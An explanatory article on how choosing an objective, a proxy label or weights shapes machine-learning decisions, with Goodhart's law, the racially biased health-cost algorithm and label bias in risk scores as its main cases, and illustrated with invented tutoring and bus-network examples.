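# Single-objective optimisation and proxy metrics in AI ethics

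## What it means to optimise for one number

Mathematical optimisation is a way of making decisions in which someone specifies the available options, picks one quantity to score them by, and searches for the option with the best score. Businesses and governments use it to route lorries, invest money and schedule staff, and developers use it to build most machine-learning systems, which are programs that derive their behaviour from data. A body of ethical literature examines the quantity being optimised. People usually care about something they cannot measure directly, such as health or learning, so they give the computer a measurable proxy instead. Critics ask who chose the proxy and what happens when a powerful system optimises it as far as possible.

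### A tutoring programme with 20 places

In an invented example, a school has 20 places for extra tutoring, and 100 pupils want one. The staff train a model on the records of earlier pupils, use it to predict how many points each applicant will gain on a standard test, and offer the places to the 20 pupils with the highest predicted gains.

The *decision variable* is what the decision-maker can set, here a list of 100 yes-or-no entries, one per pupil. The *objective function* is the quantity that the designers build the system to maximise or minimise. For the school, this is the total predicted gain of the pupils who get a place. A *constraint* is a condition that a decision must meet, however well it scores on the objective. The school's only constraint is that at most 20 entries can be yes.

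Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the general form: choose the decision x that maximises f(x), among all the x that satisfy the constraints. Let xᵢ be 1 if pupil i gets a place and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be that pupil's predicted gain. The school's problem is then:

maximise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₁₀₀x₁₀₀, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ ≤ 20

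Sorting the pupils by predicted gain and taking the top 20 gives the highest total, so there is no need to compare the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ ways to fill the 20 places.

The *construct* is what the school cares about but cannot observe directly, which here is learning. The *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the construct, here the points gained on the test. The *label* is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here the gain written in each earlier pupil's file. The proxy and the label often look identical, but they can differ when a file is wrong or incomplete, for instance because a pupil missed the second test. A construct can also have several proxies that conflict. *Social Data*, a review of the pitfalls of research on social-media data, notes that two metrics for the same thing, such as user satisfaction, may be inconsistent.

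A model can make perfect predictions of the wrong quantity. Suppose it correctly predicts that Anna will gain 12 points with tutoring and Ben will gain 8, so Anna gets the place. Without tutoring, Anna would have gained 11 points and Ben only 2, so tutoring adds one point for her and six for him. The staff chose to predict students' total gain with tutoring, when they probably wanted to predict how much of it tutoring would cause.

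Some parts of the case are facts and others are decisions that somebody made:

| Part | Fact | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variable | 100 pupils applied | A place is all or nothing, and nobody gets half the sessions |
| Constraint | The budget pays for 20 places | The school reserves no places for any group |
| Objective function | The predictions add up to a total | A point counts the same for a struggling pupil as for a strong one |
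| Proxy | The test gives a score to everyone who sits it | This test, at the end of term, stands for learning |
| Label | Earlier pupils' gains are on file | The model predicts total gain, whatever caused it |

Once the right-hand column is settled, the list of 20 names follows by arithmetic. A parent who objects to the list has to object to something in that column, or to the accuracy of the predictions.

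### Training is already optimisation

The school optimises twice, first to train the model and then to rank people, because training is also a search for the best score. Laufer and colleagues use the simplest case, fitting a straight line through data points. The decision variables are the slope and the intercept. The objective is to minimise the *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the recorded outcomes, usually the sum of the squared errors. Larger models have far more parameters, but the procedure has the same form.

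Whoever chooses the loss decides whether many small errors are worse than a few large ones. Suppose the school tests two models on 100 earlier pupils. One model is wrong by 2 points for every pupil. The other is exactly right for 96 pupils and wrong by 11 points for the remaining four, who might all be recent arrivals in the country. The first model has the lower total squared error, 400 against 484, but the second has the lower total absolute error, 44 against 200. Laufer and colleagues point out that developers sometimes choose a loss because it is easy to compute with.

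In most settings, a measure exists before it becomes a target, for example when a manager attaches a bonus to it. In deep learning, the training of large neural networks, the measure is the target by definition. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) base their critique in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* on this difference, and infer that AI heightens any risks of optimising metrics.

The pupils in a file of old test scores cannot react to the model, so one common way that targets become unreliable is ruled out during training. The model can still fit the quirks of the old records and do poorly on new pupils. Developers call this overfitting, and they look for it by testing the model on records they held back. That test cannot reveal a gap between the label and the construct, because the held-back records contain the same label, so a model can pass every technical check and still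 predict the wrong thing.

### From monetary policy to machine learning

The worry about targets is older than machine learning, and its best-known version, Goodhart's law, began as a joke about central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks were trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country chose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 explained part of the breakdown, but he was struck that it seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

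At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says he based it on only limited observation. Luck could explain some of what he saw, because a relationship that looks like the most stable of several probably owes part of its record to chance. Without that luck, the chosen measures would fall back towards the others, but they would not do worse than the others.

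Goodhart attributes his law to two mechanisms. People subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, which is also the core of the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy models. The authorities want to show success, so they may overlook manipulation that makes their results look better.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been working on a similar problem in social policy, and he presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He was writing about social indicators, which are statistics, such as crime rates, that officials use to track the state of a society. According to *Campbell's Law*, an encyclopedia-style entry, he held that the more a society bases its decisions on an indicator, the more it invites corruption and the more likely the indicator is to damage the activity it was meant to track.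 One of his examples is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers can raise that share by not recording complaints until they have solved them, or by offering offenders plea bargains in return for confessions to further crimes that they did not commit. Campbell's claim goes further than Goodhart's, since the police work itself gets worse in addition to the statistic becoming less informative.

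Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated Goodhart's law as a rule that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and gave the law the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was thinking of examinations, among other things. The more everyone expects high marks, the less the marks distinguish one student from another.

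Each retelling made Goodhart's law broader, and in its broadest form it is false. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* repeats a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease. This still holds when governments promote hand-washing through rules for food workers and lessons in schools, presumably because hand-washing itself prevents disease. So the law describes a tendency, and whether it applies depends on how the measure and the goal are connected. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this connection can fail.

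Discussions of AI ethics had taken up the law by 2018. Thomas and Uminsky cite Green's survey of the field from that year, which raised the worry that an algorithm might learn to give appealing answers instead of accurate ones. Thomas (2019) made a broader case in a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, which collected examples of automated systems, including essay graders and teacher ratings, that did well on their metric but treated the people affected badly. She and David Uminsky, her colleague at the University of San Francisco, expanded the post into the 2020 paper, and *Patterns* published the final version (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022). Their first principle is that any metric is just a proxy for what you really care about. That is a little too strong, since the number of tutoring places filled is simply the number of places filled, but it fairly describes most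 of the quantities that anyone would want an AI system to improve.

### Where the choices enter

Laufer and colleagues look for value judgements at each of four steps in the life cycle of an optimisation: modelling, measurement, computing and application. They start earlier than Goodhart and Campbell, who were concerned with what happens after somebody adopts a target.

Modelling means writing down the decision, the objective and the constraints, which involves choosing which goals to include. If the school also wants to help poorer pupils catch up, it can add that goal to the objective or make it a constraint, and the two may produce different lists. If it does neither, the goal has no effect. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and ends up with a factory with dangerous conditions. The designer may not have known about the danger, or may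 have known and left it out of the model. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so assigning blame requires evidence from outside the model.

At the measurement step, the designers decide what to count and how. A delivery firm that plans its routes may assume a fixed fuel efficiency for every lorry so that it doesn't have to measure speeds and traffic lights. The school has to decide when to test. A test at the end of term is easier to run and gives results sooner, while one a year later would show what the pupils retained, and might favour different pupils. Designers also have to decide whether to allow for error. Ignoring it can lead to bad choices, because an optimiser selects high scores and some scores are high by mistake. Investors found that Harry Markowitz's method for balancing a portfolio gave too much weight in practice to the assets with the largest estimation errors.

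Computing is a purely technical step in the school's simple problem. If the tutors taught groups of four and each group needed a free hour in common, however, the best list might be very hard to find. The staff could solve a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem that might, for example, permit half-places. They could also use an approximation algorithm, which guarantees a total within a known factor of the best. Somebody then has to decide how close is close enough. Two lists whose totals differ by 2 per cent may have few names in common, so a tolerance that hardly matters to the school could matter a great deal to a pupil. Laufer and colleagues accept approximation, but they object when people use it without stating the guarantee and still call the result optimal.

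The last choice, at the application step, is whether to act on the answer. Acting on it assumes that the model fits the situation and that this decision does not affect later ones. If the school trains next year's model only on pupils who received tutoring this year, the model will learn about the sort of pupil the school already selects. Laufer and colleagues cite PredPol, policing software that directed officers to places with a history of recorded crime. Later studies used simulations of repeated decisions to explain how such a system can amplify its own bias. Laufer and colleagues add that the right decision is sometimes not to use the tool.

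The paper is conceptual, and its cases are illustrations. It establishes that any optimisation involves these choices, but leaves the question of how often people make them carelessly to empirical research.

### "Optimal" is not a justification

Laufer and colleagues also object when officials and companies call a decision "optimal" as though that proved it was right. Suppose the school must fill all 20 places, but its objective is to minimise predicted gains instead of maximising them. The optimal choice for this new objective is the 20 pupils with the lowest predicted gains.

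Any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem. Suppose the head teacher has already promised the places to the children of 20 friends. If the objective is the number of those children on the list, the promised list is the unique optimum. Mathematically, this problem is no different from one whose objective was chosen in good faith. Laufer and colleagues therefore consider it a category error to call something "optimal" without stating the decision and the goal, and they suspect that in contested matters such as sentencing or school admissions the word is used to deflect scrutiny.

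Once the decision and the objective are stated, calling an option "optimal" means that no permitted option scores higher on that objective. Someone who accepts the objective, the constraints and the predictions can't complain that a better option was available, and someone who rejects the chosen option has to say which of the three is at fault. This helps public debate, though much less than the word "optimal" suggests.

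### The case for metrics

Few of the critics want to give up measurement. Thomas and Uminsky say that metrics should not be thrown out, since data help people test hypotheses and get beyond gut instinct. Without a score, the school's head teacher would probably choose based on impressions and which parents had telephoned. That procedure also favours some pupils over others, but it leaves no record that anybody could check.

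A number makes comparison possible. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, an industry case study, argues that auditors need metrics because organisations that pay for better governance want to show tangible improvements, and because normative judgements need a baseline.

Metrics can also be used to detect unequal treatment, including treatment that other metrics caused. Laufer and colleagues recount how Ziad Obermeyer's research team found that a widely used American health algorithm recommended too few Black patients for extra care. The team could trace the mechanism because, unusually, it had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective function. Researchers have no such access to a doctor's private judgement. The ability to detect and trace unequal treatment is perhaps the best argument for metrics, since the critics' own evidence depends on it.

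A published rule also restrains the person in charge. If the school announces that it ranks by predicted gain, the head teacher cannot quietly move a friend's child up the list. That discretion passes to whoever wrote the rule, who exercises it once for everybody, usually with less attention from parents. Strathern grants that accountability is an important value, but still concludes that auditing can endanger the work it audits.

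*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes a recurring cycle in which enthusiasts expect statistics to guide society rationally, and practitioners become unduly pessimistic when they do not. When a metric fails, *Building less-flawed metrics* advises reconsidering its purpose before abandoning numbers altogether. The school, for instance, could keep its test but stop using it to rank pupils. It could draw the 20 tutoring places by lot among the pupils whom teachers consider to be behind, then compare the scores of those who won a place with those who did not. Unlike the original ranking, this comparison would measure what tutoring adds, although it would be rough with only 20 places and reliable only as long as nobody's job depended on the result.

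## Choosing the proxy that a model learns to predict

Someone must choose the label before training can start. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing to the patients who need it most, but its records don't measure need directly. It could train a model to predict each patient's medical bills for the next year, their emergency admissions, or how many of their illnesses will flare up. A sick patient who rarely sees a doctor may rank low on predicted bills but high on predicted flare-ups. Choosing a label is therefore partly a decision about whose need counts, even when it looks like a choice of whichever data are easiest to get.

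### Health costs in place of health need

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies one of the largest of these tools, which Laufer and colleagues also use as an example.

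The health systems want to find the patients who will benefit most from the programme, which would require estimating its causal effect on each patient. To avoid this, they assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most, and the manufacturer uses future cost in place of need. The model takes one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, and predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those of their patients who scored above the 55th.

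The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and they compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. If R is the risk score and H is a measure of illness, a score that reflects need equally well in both groups should satisfy:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race, but Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Using earlier clinical studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood sugar control alone would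 correspond to a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

They then ran the same comparison with cost in place of illness, and found that the algorithm predicted cost, as its manufacturer had designed it to, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

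Both results follow from a gap in spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. So when a Black patient and a White patient have the same predicted cost, the Black patient is usually sicker. A model that predicted cost more accurately would reproduce the spending gap more closely.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other causes. Poorer patients find it harder to reach care because of distance, work or childcare, and race may also affect how patients and doctors interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors were more likely to accept recommended preventive care. The study does not estimate how much each cause contributes to the lower spending.

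To show how the disparity affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps used the patients' actual conditions, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so the 46.5 per cent figure is closer to a measure of the problem than to a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

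### What changing the label achieved

The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label each time. One model predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table uses records held back from training and describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

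| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, but a developer who looked only at the three columns on predictive performance might see little reason to prefer one label to another. The new label selects a group that accounts for a smaller part of total spending, so a health system that only wanted to find expensive patients would be right to predict cost. But according to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and the top and bottom rows differ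 by only half a percentage point on avoidable costs.

Doctors make most of the enrolment decisions, but there is no clear evidence that they corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

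The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the existing predictors and training procedure but replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The experiment used past records, and the paper describes a corrected product as a goal for later development. Outsiders could not easily follow up because the paper did not name the algorithm. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings.

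Using a better label still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra nursing. The study did not test this, and some patients may be too ill for extra nursing to make much difference.

### When extra data make a prediction worse

Replacing the label is the direct remedy, but developers often have only the flawed label to train on. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that the common rule of giving a model all available data can fail when there is *label bias*, a systematic gap between the recorded label and the true outcome. The rule assumes that useful data will help and useless data will do no harm.

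Their main example is the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. Judges want to know whether the person will commit another crime. The data show only whether the police arrested them again, which depends partly on where they live. (Arrest data can also influence where police patrol next, but the argument does not need this.)

A hypothetical case shows how adding the neighbourhood can backfire. Two neighbourhoods each contain 100 frequent offenders, who commit four offences a year, and 100 occasional offenders, who commit one. Each offence has a 50% chance of leading to an arrest in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a 10% chance in the lightly policed one. After a year, about 94 frequent and 50 occasional offenders have an arrest record in the heavily policed neighbourhood, compared with about 34 frequent and 10 occasional offenders in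 the lightly policed one.

Among people with a record, those from the heavily policed neighbourhood have a 79 per cent chance of another arrest within a year if everyone carries on as before, against 29 per cent for those from the lightly policed one. But they will commit fewer offences on average, about 3.0 against 3.3, because light policing mostly catches people who offend often. A model trained on arrests will learn to rate people from the heavily policed neighbourhood as higher risk, which is correct for arrests but the wrong way round for offending.

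The general result needs some notation. Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the label. Let X stand for the features already in the model, such as past arrests, and Z for the feature that someone proposes to add, such as the neighbourhood. The smaller model predicts Ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X], and the larger one predicts Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by:

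E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = G − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

Here G = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)], the amount by which Z improves predictions of the label. G is never negative, so if the larger model's predictions are negatively correlated with the true outcome among people who share the same X, the right-hand side is positive and the larger model is worse.

When Z enters the larger model linearly, as f(X) + cZ, this becomes a condition on signs. The developer should leave Z out if

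sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

That is, among people who are alike on the other features, Z is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same conclusion holds if Z is uncorrelated with the true outcome among these people, as long as adding Z changes the predictions.

Opposite signs always make predictions worse, but a feature with the right sign can too. By the formula, this happens if the label exaggerates the feature's effect more than twofold. If a model trained on arrests adds 10 points of risk for a neighbourhood when it should add 4, the error is 6 points, whereas leaving the neighbourhood out gives an error of 4. But if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, more information generally helps, so the usual advice is sound.

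In practice, the developer can calculate the correlation between Z and the label but usually cannot observe the correlation between Z and the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. They fitted one model on age and past arrests, and another that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data did not record actual offending, so they simulated it, using a number ρ for how much more or less likely people from those districts were to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The smaller model predicted simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the larger one did so when ρ was sufficiently positive. The simulation cannot establish the true value of ρ, so it supports leaving the district out only for those who already think ρ is low.

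Their health test uses a synthetic version of the hospital data rather than simulating an outcome. Obermeyer's team released this version to protect patients' privacy, and it approximates the statistical patterns of the original. The researchers trained two models to predict cost. The larger had 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographics, and the smaller had 128, all about current health. They then counted how many patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

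This is good evidence that the effect can occur outside a constructed example. But it comes from only one dataset, and the researchers removed 22 predictors together, so the result does not show which of them caused the effect. Past spending seems the most likely cause, since it reflects the same gap in access to care as the label.

### Tests for a proxy

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, called constructs, and have developed tests of how good a measure is. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these tests to machine learning, where developers mostly check how well a model predicts the label on new data. *Reliability* is whether a measure gives similar results when the construct has not changed. They mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in one year, which is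 implausible. *Construct validity* is whether a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure, and they divide it into seven aspects.

They test the health algorithm for content, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity. The table adds the remaining tests, using figures from the hospital study.

| Test | What it asks | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the measure stay the same when the construct does? | Doubtful for one year's bills, which a single operation can inflate. A stable measure could still repeat the same bias every year. |
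| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Passes. Sicker patients generally cost more. |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Fails. Cost reflects access to care as well as health. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other accepted measures of the construct? | Largely passes. Predictions of cost and of illness are highly correlated. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something it should not? | Fails. Spending differs by race among equally ill patients. |
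| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Passes overall, but fails when Black and White patients are compared at equal scores. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what is already known about the construct? | Partly. Black patients cost 12% more on average, but had 58% more active illnesses. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Fails. Sick Black patients lose places to healthier White patients. |

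Jacobs and Wallach depart from the paper in their entry on discriminant validity. They point out that only 18 per cent of the patients identified for the programme were Black, and treat this as contrary to what racial health disparities would suggest. But Black patients made up only about 12 per cent of the sample, so the algorithm selected more of them than their share of the population. The figure looks low only relative to how ill they were, and showing that requires comparing patients with equal scores.

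The cost label may have stayed in use for so long because it does reasonably well on the tests in the table that use overall averages and correlations. It does badly on those that require a theory of where the numbers come from or a comparison between groups. Agreement with other tools is weak evidence that a tool is valid if they all share the same flaw. The Society of Actuaries, for example, had evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that criminal risk scores will tend to agree with each other if they all treat arrests as crimes.

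Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that even proper validity testing would have missed the problem, because it would have accepted cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use and approved the model. They propose a broader test, which they call representational veracity, of whether data still represent people accurately and responsibly when someone uses the data. The test also covers whether the construct being measured is an ethically appropriate target.

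Their argument depends on a change of construct. Cost may be a valid measure of the use of care, but the algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. An evaluator who takes need as the construct can reject cost on content validity alone, or on predictive validity alone if they compare racial groups. Jacobs and Wallach also count a measure's consequences as part of its validity, and they would not use a measure whose consequences compromise values that people want to uphold. This covers much of what Adebamowo and colleagues find missing.

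The argument is stronger against a narrower practice of validation. A company that openly aimed to predict the use of care could pass most of the tests in the table, and only the last would give it a reason to reconsider. Evaluators who consider consequences outside their responsibility would then approve the model. The article lists ten questions for journal editors and ethics committees, including whether a negative label could mean that a patient was never tested, rather than that the patient did not have the disease.

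That question also applies to the label that Obermeyer's team preferred. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients have less access to care, they may also have more undiagnosed illness, and the count would understate their need. The true gap at equal scores could then be larger than 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results give a partial check, but only for patients who had tests.

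### Searching for a bad label by computer

Answering questions like these requires knowledge of how a hospital works, and some researchers have looked for a statistical warning sign that requires less of it. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) present a method called AEquity, based on the idea that if a label means the same thing in two groups, the people who receive it in each group should have broadly similar data otherwise.

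The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers take the patients in one group who have a given label, train the network on samples of increasing size, and track how fast the reconstruction error falls. They use the shape of this curve to estimate how much data the network needs to learn the patterns in these patients' records. They express this estimate, called AEq, as a base-2 logarithm of the sample size. Then they repeat the process for patients in the other group with the same label. A large difference between the two AEq values suggests that the label puts different kinds of patients into the same category.

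The researchers tested the method on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, about 3 per cent of the total, split equally by race. Among patients whom the total-cost label placed at high risk, the difference in AEq between Black and White patients was 0.47, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.52. AEq uses a base-2 scale, so this difference means that one group needs about 1.4 times as much data as the other. When the researchers used active chronic conditions as the label, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so they could not distinguish the difference from zero. Even with this small sample, the method detected a difference for the cost label but not for the health label. Comparing accuracy would not have done so, because models predict all of these labels about equally well for both races.

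This result is promising, but it comes from a case where the answer was already known. Among low-risk patients, the differences remained statistically significant for every label, including chronic conditions. AEquity also cannot identify the cause of a difference, which may be unrelated to a faulty label. It could also miss a label that misrepresents both groups in the same way.

In a second test, Gulamali and colleagues used a national American health survey to compare death within one year and death within five years as labels. The difference in AEq between Black and White participants was 1.00 for one-year mortality and 0.60 for five-year mortality, so the five-year label scored better. But a death within one year is presumably recorded about as accurately as a death within five, and a doctor deciding whom to treat urgently may need the one-year prediction, whatever the difference in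 AEq. The method is best used to flag labels for review, and the choice of a replacement still depends on what the prediction is for.

### When nobody can observe the true outcome

Developers can reply that they lack the data this advice requires. If they could observe need or offending, they would have trained the model on it. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem, because flagging a label is of limited use without a better one to replace it, and experts' time is expensive.

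Sometimes a better outcome to predict is available but nobody has thought to use it. Adebamowo and colleagues describe Pierson and colleagues' study of knee X-rays. Radiologists normally grade the damage they see, but their grades leave much of the racial difference in knee pain unexplained. Pierson's team trained a model to predict the pain that patients reported, and its measure of severity explained considerably more of that difference.

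In other cases, researchers can measure the true outcome for a sample that is too small to train a model but large enough to compare models trained on the proxy, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest. A hospital could have nurses assess several hundred patients in person, then check which model ranks the neediest highest. The sample would need enough patients from each group to reveal the kind of disparity that Obermeyer's team found. Researchers can even estimate some kinds of crime. One study that Zanger-Tishler's team cites used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and another used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding. The researchers could then compare behaviour with police records.

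If developers cannot collect even a small sample, they can train models on several proxies and see whether the decisions change. In the hospital study the decisions changed a great deal, which showed that the choice of label needed a justification. Unchanged decisions would have been reassuring only to the extent that the proxies had different weaknesses. Total costs and avoidable costs, for example, both miss people who never see a doctor.

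The remaining option is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under a range of assumptions about the truth. The simulation with ρ is an example. If one model did better across every plausible value of ρ, the developer could choose it without knowing the right value. If the answer changes within that range, as it may well for neighbourhood and crime, the analysis at least identifies the assumption people need to argue about. When the data cannot support the full claim, Adebamowo and colleagues recommend restricting it. A developer could tell a court that a score predicts arrest, and leave the court to decide whether that is a good enough reason to detain someone.

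## Combining several aims into one score

Even a perfect label measures only one thing, and most organisations want several. The school in the tutoring example might want to raise test scores and also help poorer pupils catch up. To rank options that do well on different aims, developers usually turn to *scalarisation*, which means combining several objectives into one number. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

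total score of option x = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here f₁(x) is how well option x does on the first aim, and w₁ is the weight on that aim. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between them matter. With weights of 3 and 1, a gain of one point on the first aim makes up for a loss of three points on the second. Each ratio is an exchange rate between two values, even if the developer only adjusted the weights until the results looked reasonable.

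The rate also depends on the units. If someone switches the second aim from a mark out of ten to a percentage, its numbers become ten times larger. The weights are still 3 and 1, but one old mark on the second aim now counts more than three times as much as a mark on the first.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that has to limit travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. A weighted sum of these aims fixes how much extra risk of injury is acceptable to save a minute. The engineers who would choose the weights are probably not experts in ethics or law, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road.

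### A balanced option that no weights select

Suppose the school can afford one of three tutoring plans. The staff score each plan from 0 to 10 on two aims, raising total test gains and helping poorer pupils catch up.

| Plan | Total gains | Catching up | Weighted 70:30 | Weighted 50:50 | Weighted 30:70 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strongest applicants | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
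| B: mixed groups | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: pupils furthest behind | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Many people would prefer plan B, the only one that advances both aims, but no pair of weights gives it the highest score. Let w be the weight on total gains and 1 − w the weight on catching up. Plan A then scores 10w, plan C scores 10(1 − w), and plan B always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so either A or C scores at least 5.

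Two other rules do select plan B. A max-min rule ranks each plan by its lower score, as in the last column. A floor of 3 on each aim rules out A and C. Both rules also require judgements. Max-min treats a 4 on one aim as equal to a 4 on the other, which again depends on the units. Somebody has to choose the level of the floors, and none of the plans would meet a floor of 5 on each aim.

Whether rejecting plan B is a mistake depends on whether the school can mix plans A and C. On a graph with one aim on each axis, the straight line from A to C passes through (5, 5), and B lies below it. If the school could run plan A in one term and plan C in the next, it might average 5 on both aims and do better than B. If it has to commit to one plan, it can't get that average. A plan scoring (6, 6) would lie above the line, and the weighted sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Vamplew and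 colleagues note that, in general, no weights favour an option that lies in a dip in the boundary of what is achievable.

### A value as an objective or as a constraint

A floor is a constraint, and a designer can often choose whether to treat a value as a constraint or as part of the objective. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a city that needs public transport. The city could hire private companies, which would maximise profit under a contract that guarantees some access for low-income neighbourhoods. Or it could set up a public agency to maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but the residents may get very different services.

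Some invented figures show how. The city has four possible bus networks:

| Low-income residents near a stop | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| 50% | £5m |
| 60% | £4m |
| 70% | £1m |
| 80% | −£3m |

If the contract requires at least 60 per cent, the company will serve exactly 60 per cent, because serving more would reduce its profit. A public agency with a £3m subsidy will serve 80 per cent. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints in this way. A property developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will probably build the minimum number. A constraint can also have no effect, as a requirement of 50 per cent would here.

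The public version is not always more generous. An agency that had to break even would serve 70 per cent, but one that had to return £5m a year to the city would serve only 50 per cent, fewer than the private company serves under its contract. Some values also make poor sole objectives. Car companies advertise safety as their highest aim, but Laufer and colleagues point out that the safest car would be one that is never driven.

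The city could also reach 60 per cent with a weight, by paying the company £200,000 for each percentage point of access. Unlike a constraint, though, a weight stops protecting a value once the cost is high enough. If the step from 50 to 60 per cent came to cost £3m instead of £1m, the company would cut its service back to 50 per cent, because the payment for those ten points is only £2m. Under the contract, which sets a constraint, it would have to keep serving 60 per cent and accept a lower profit.

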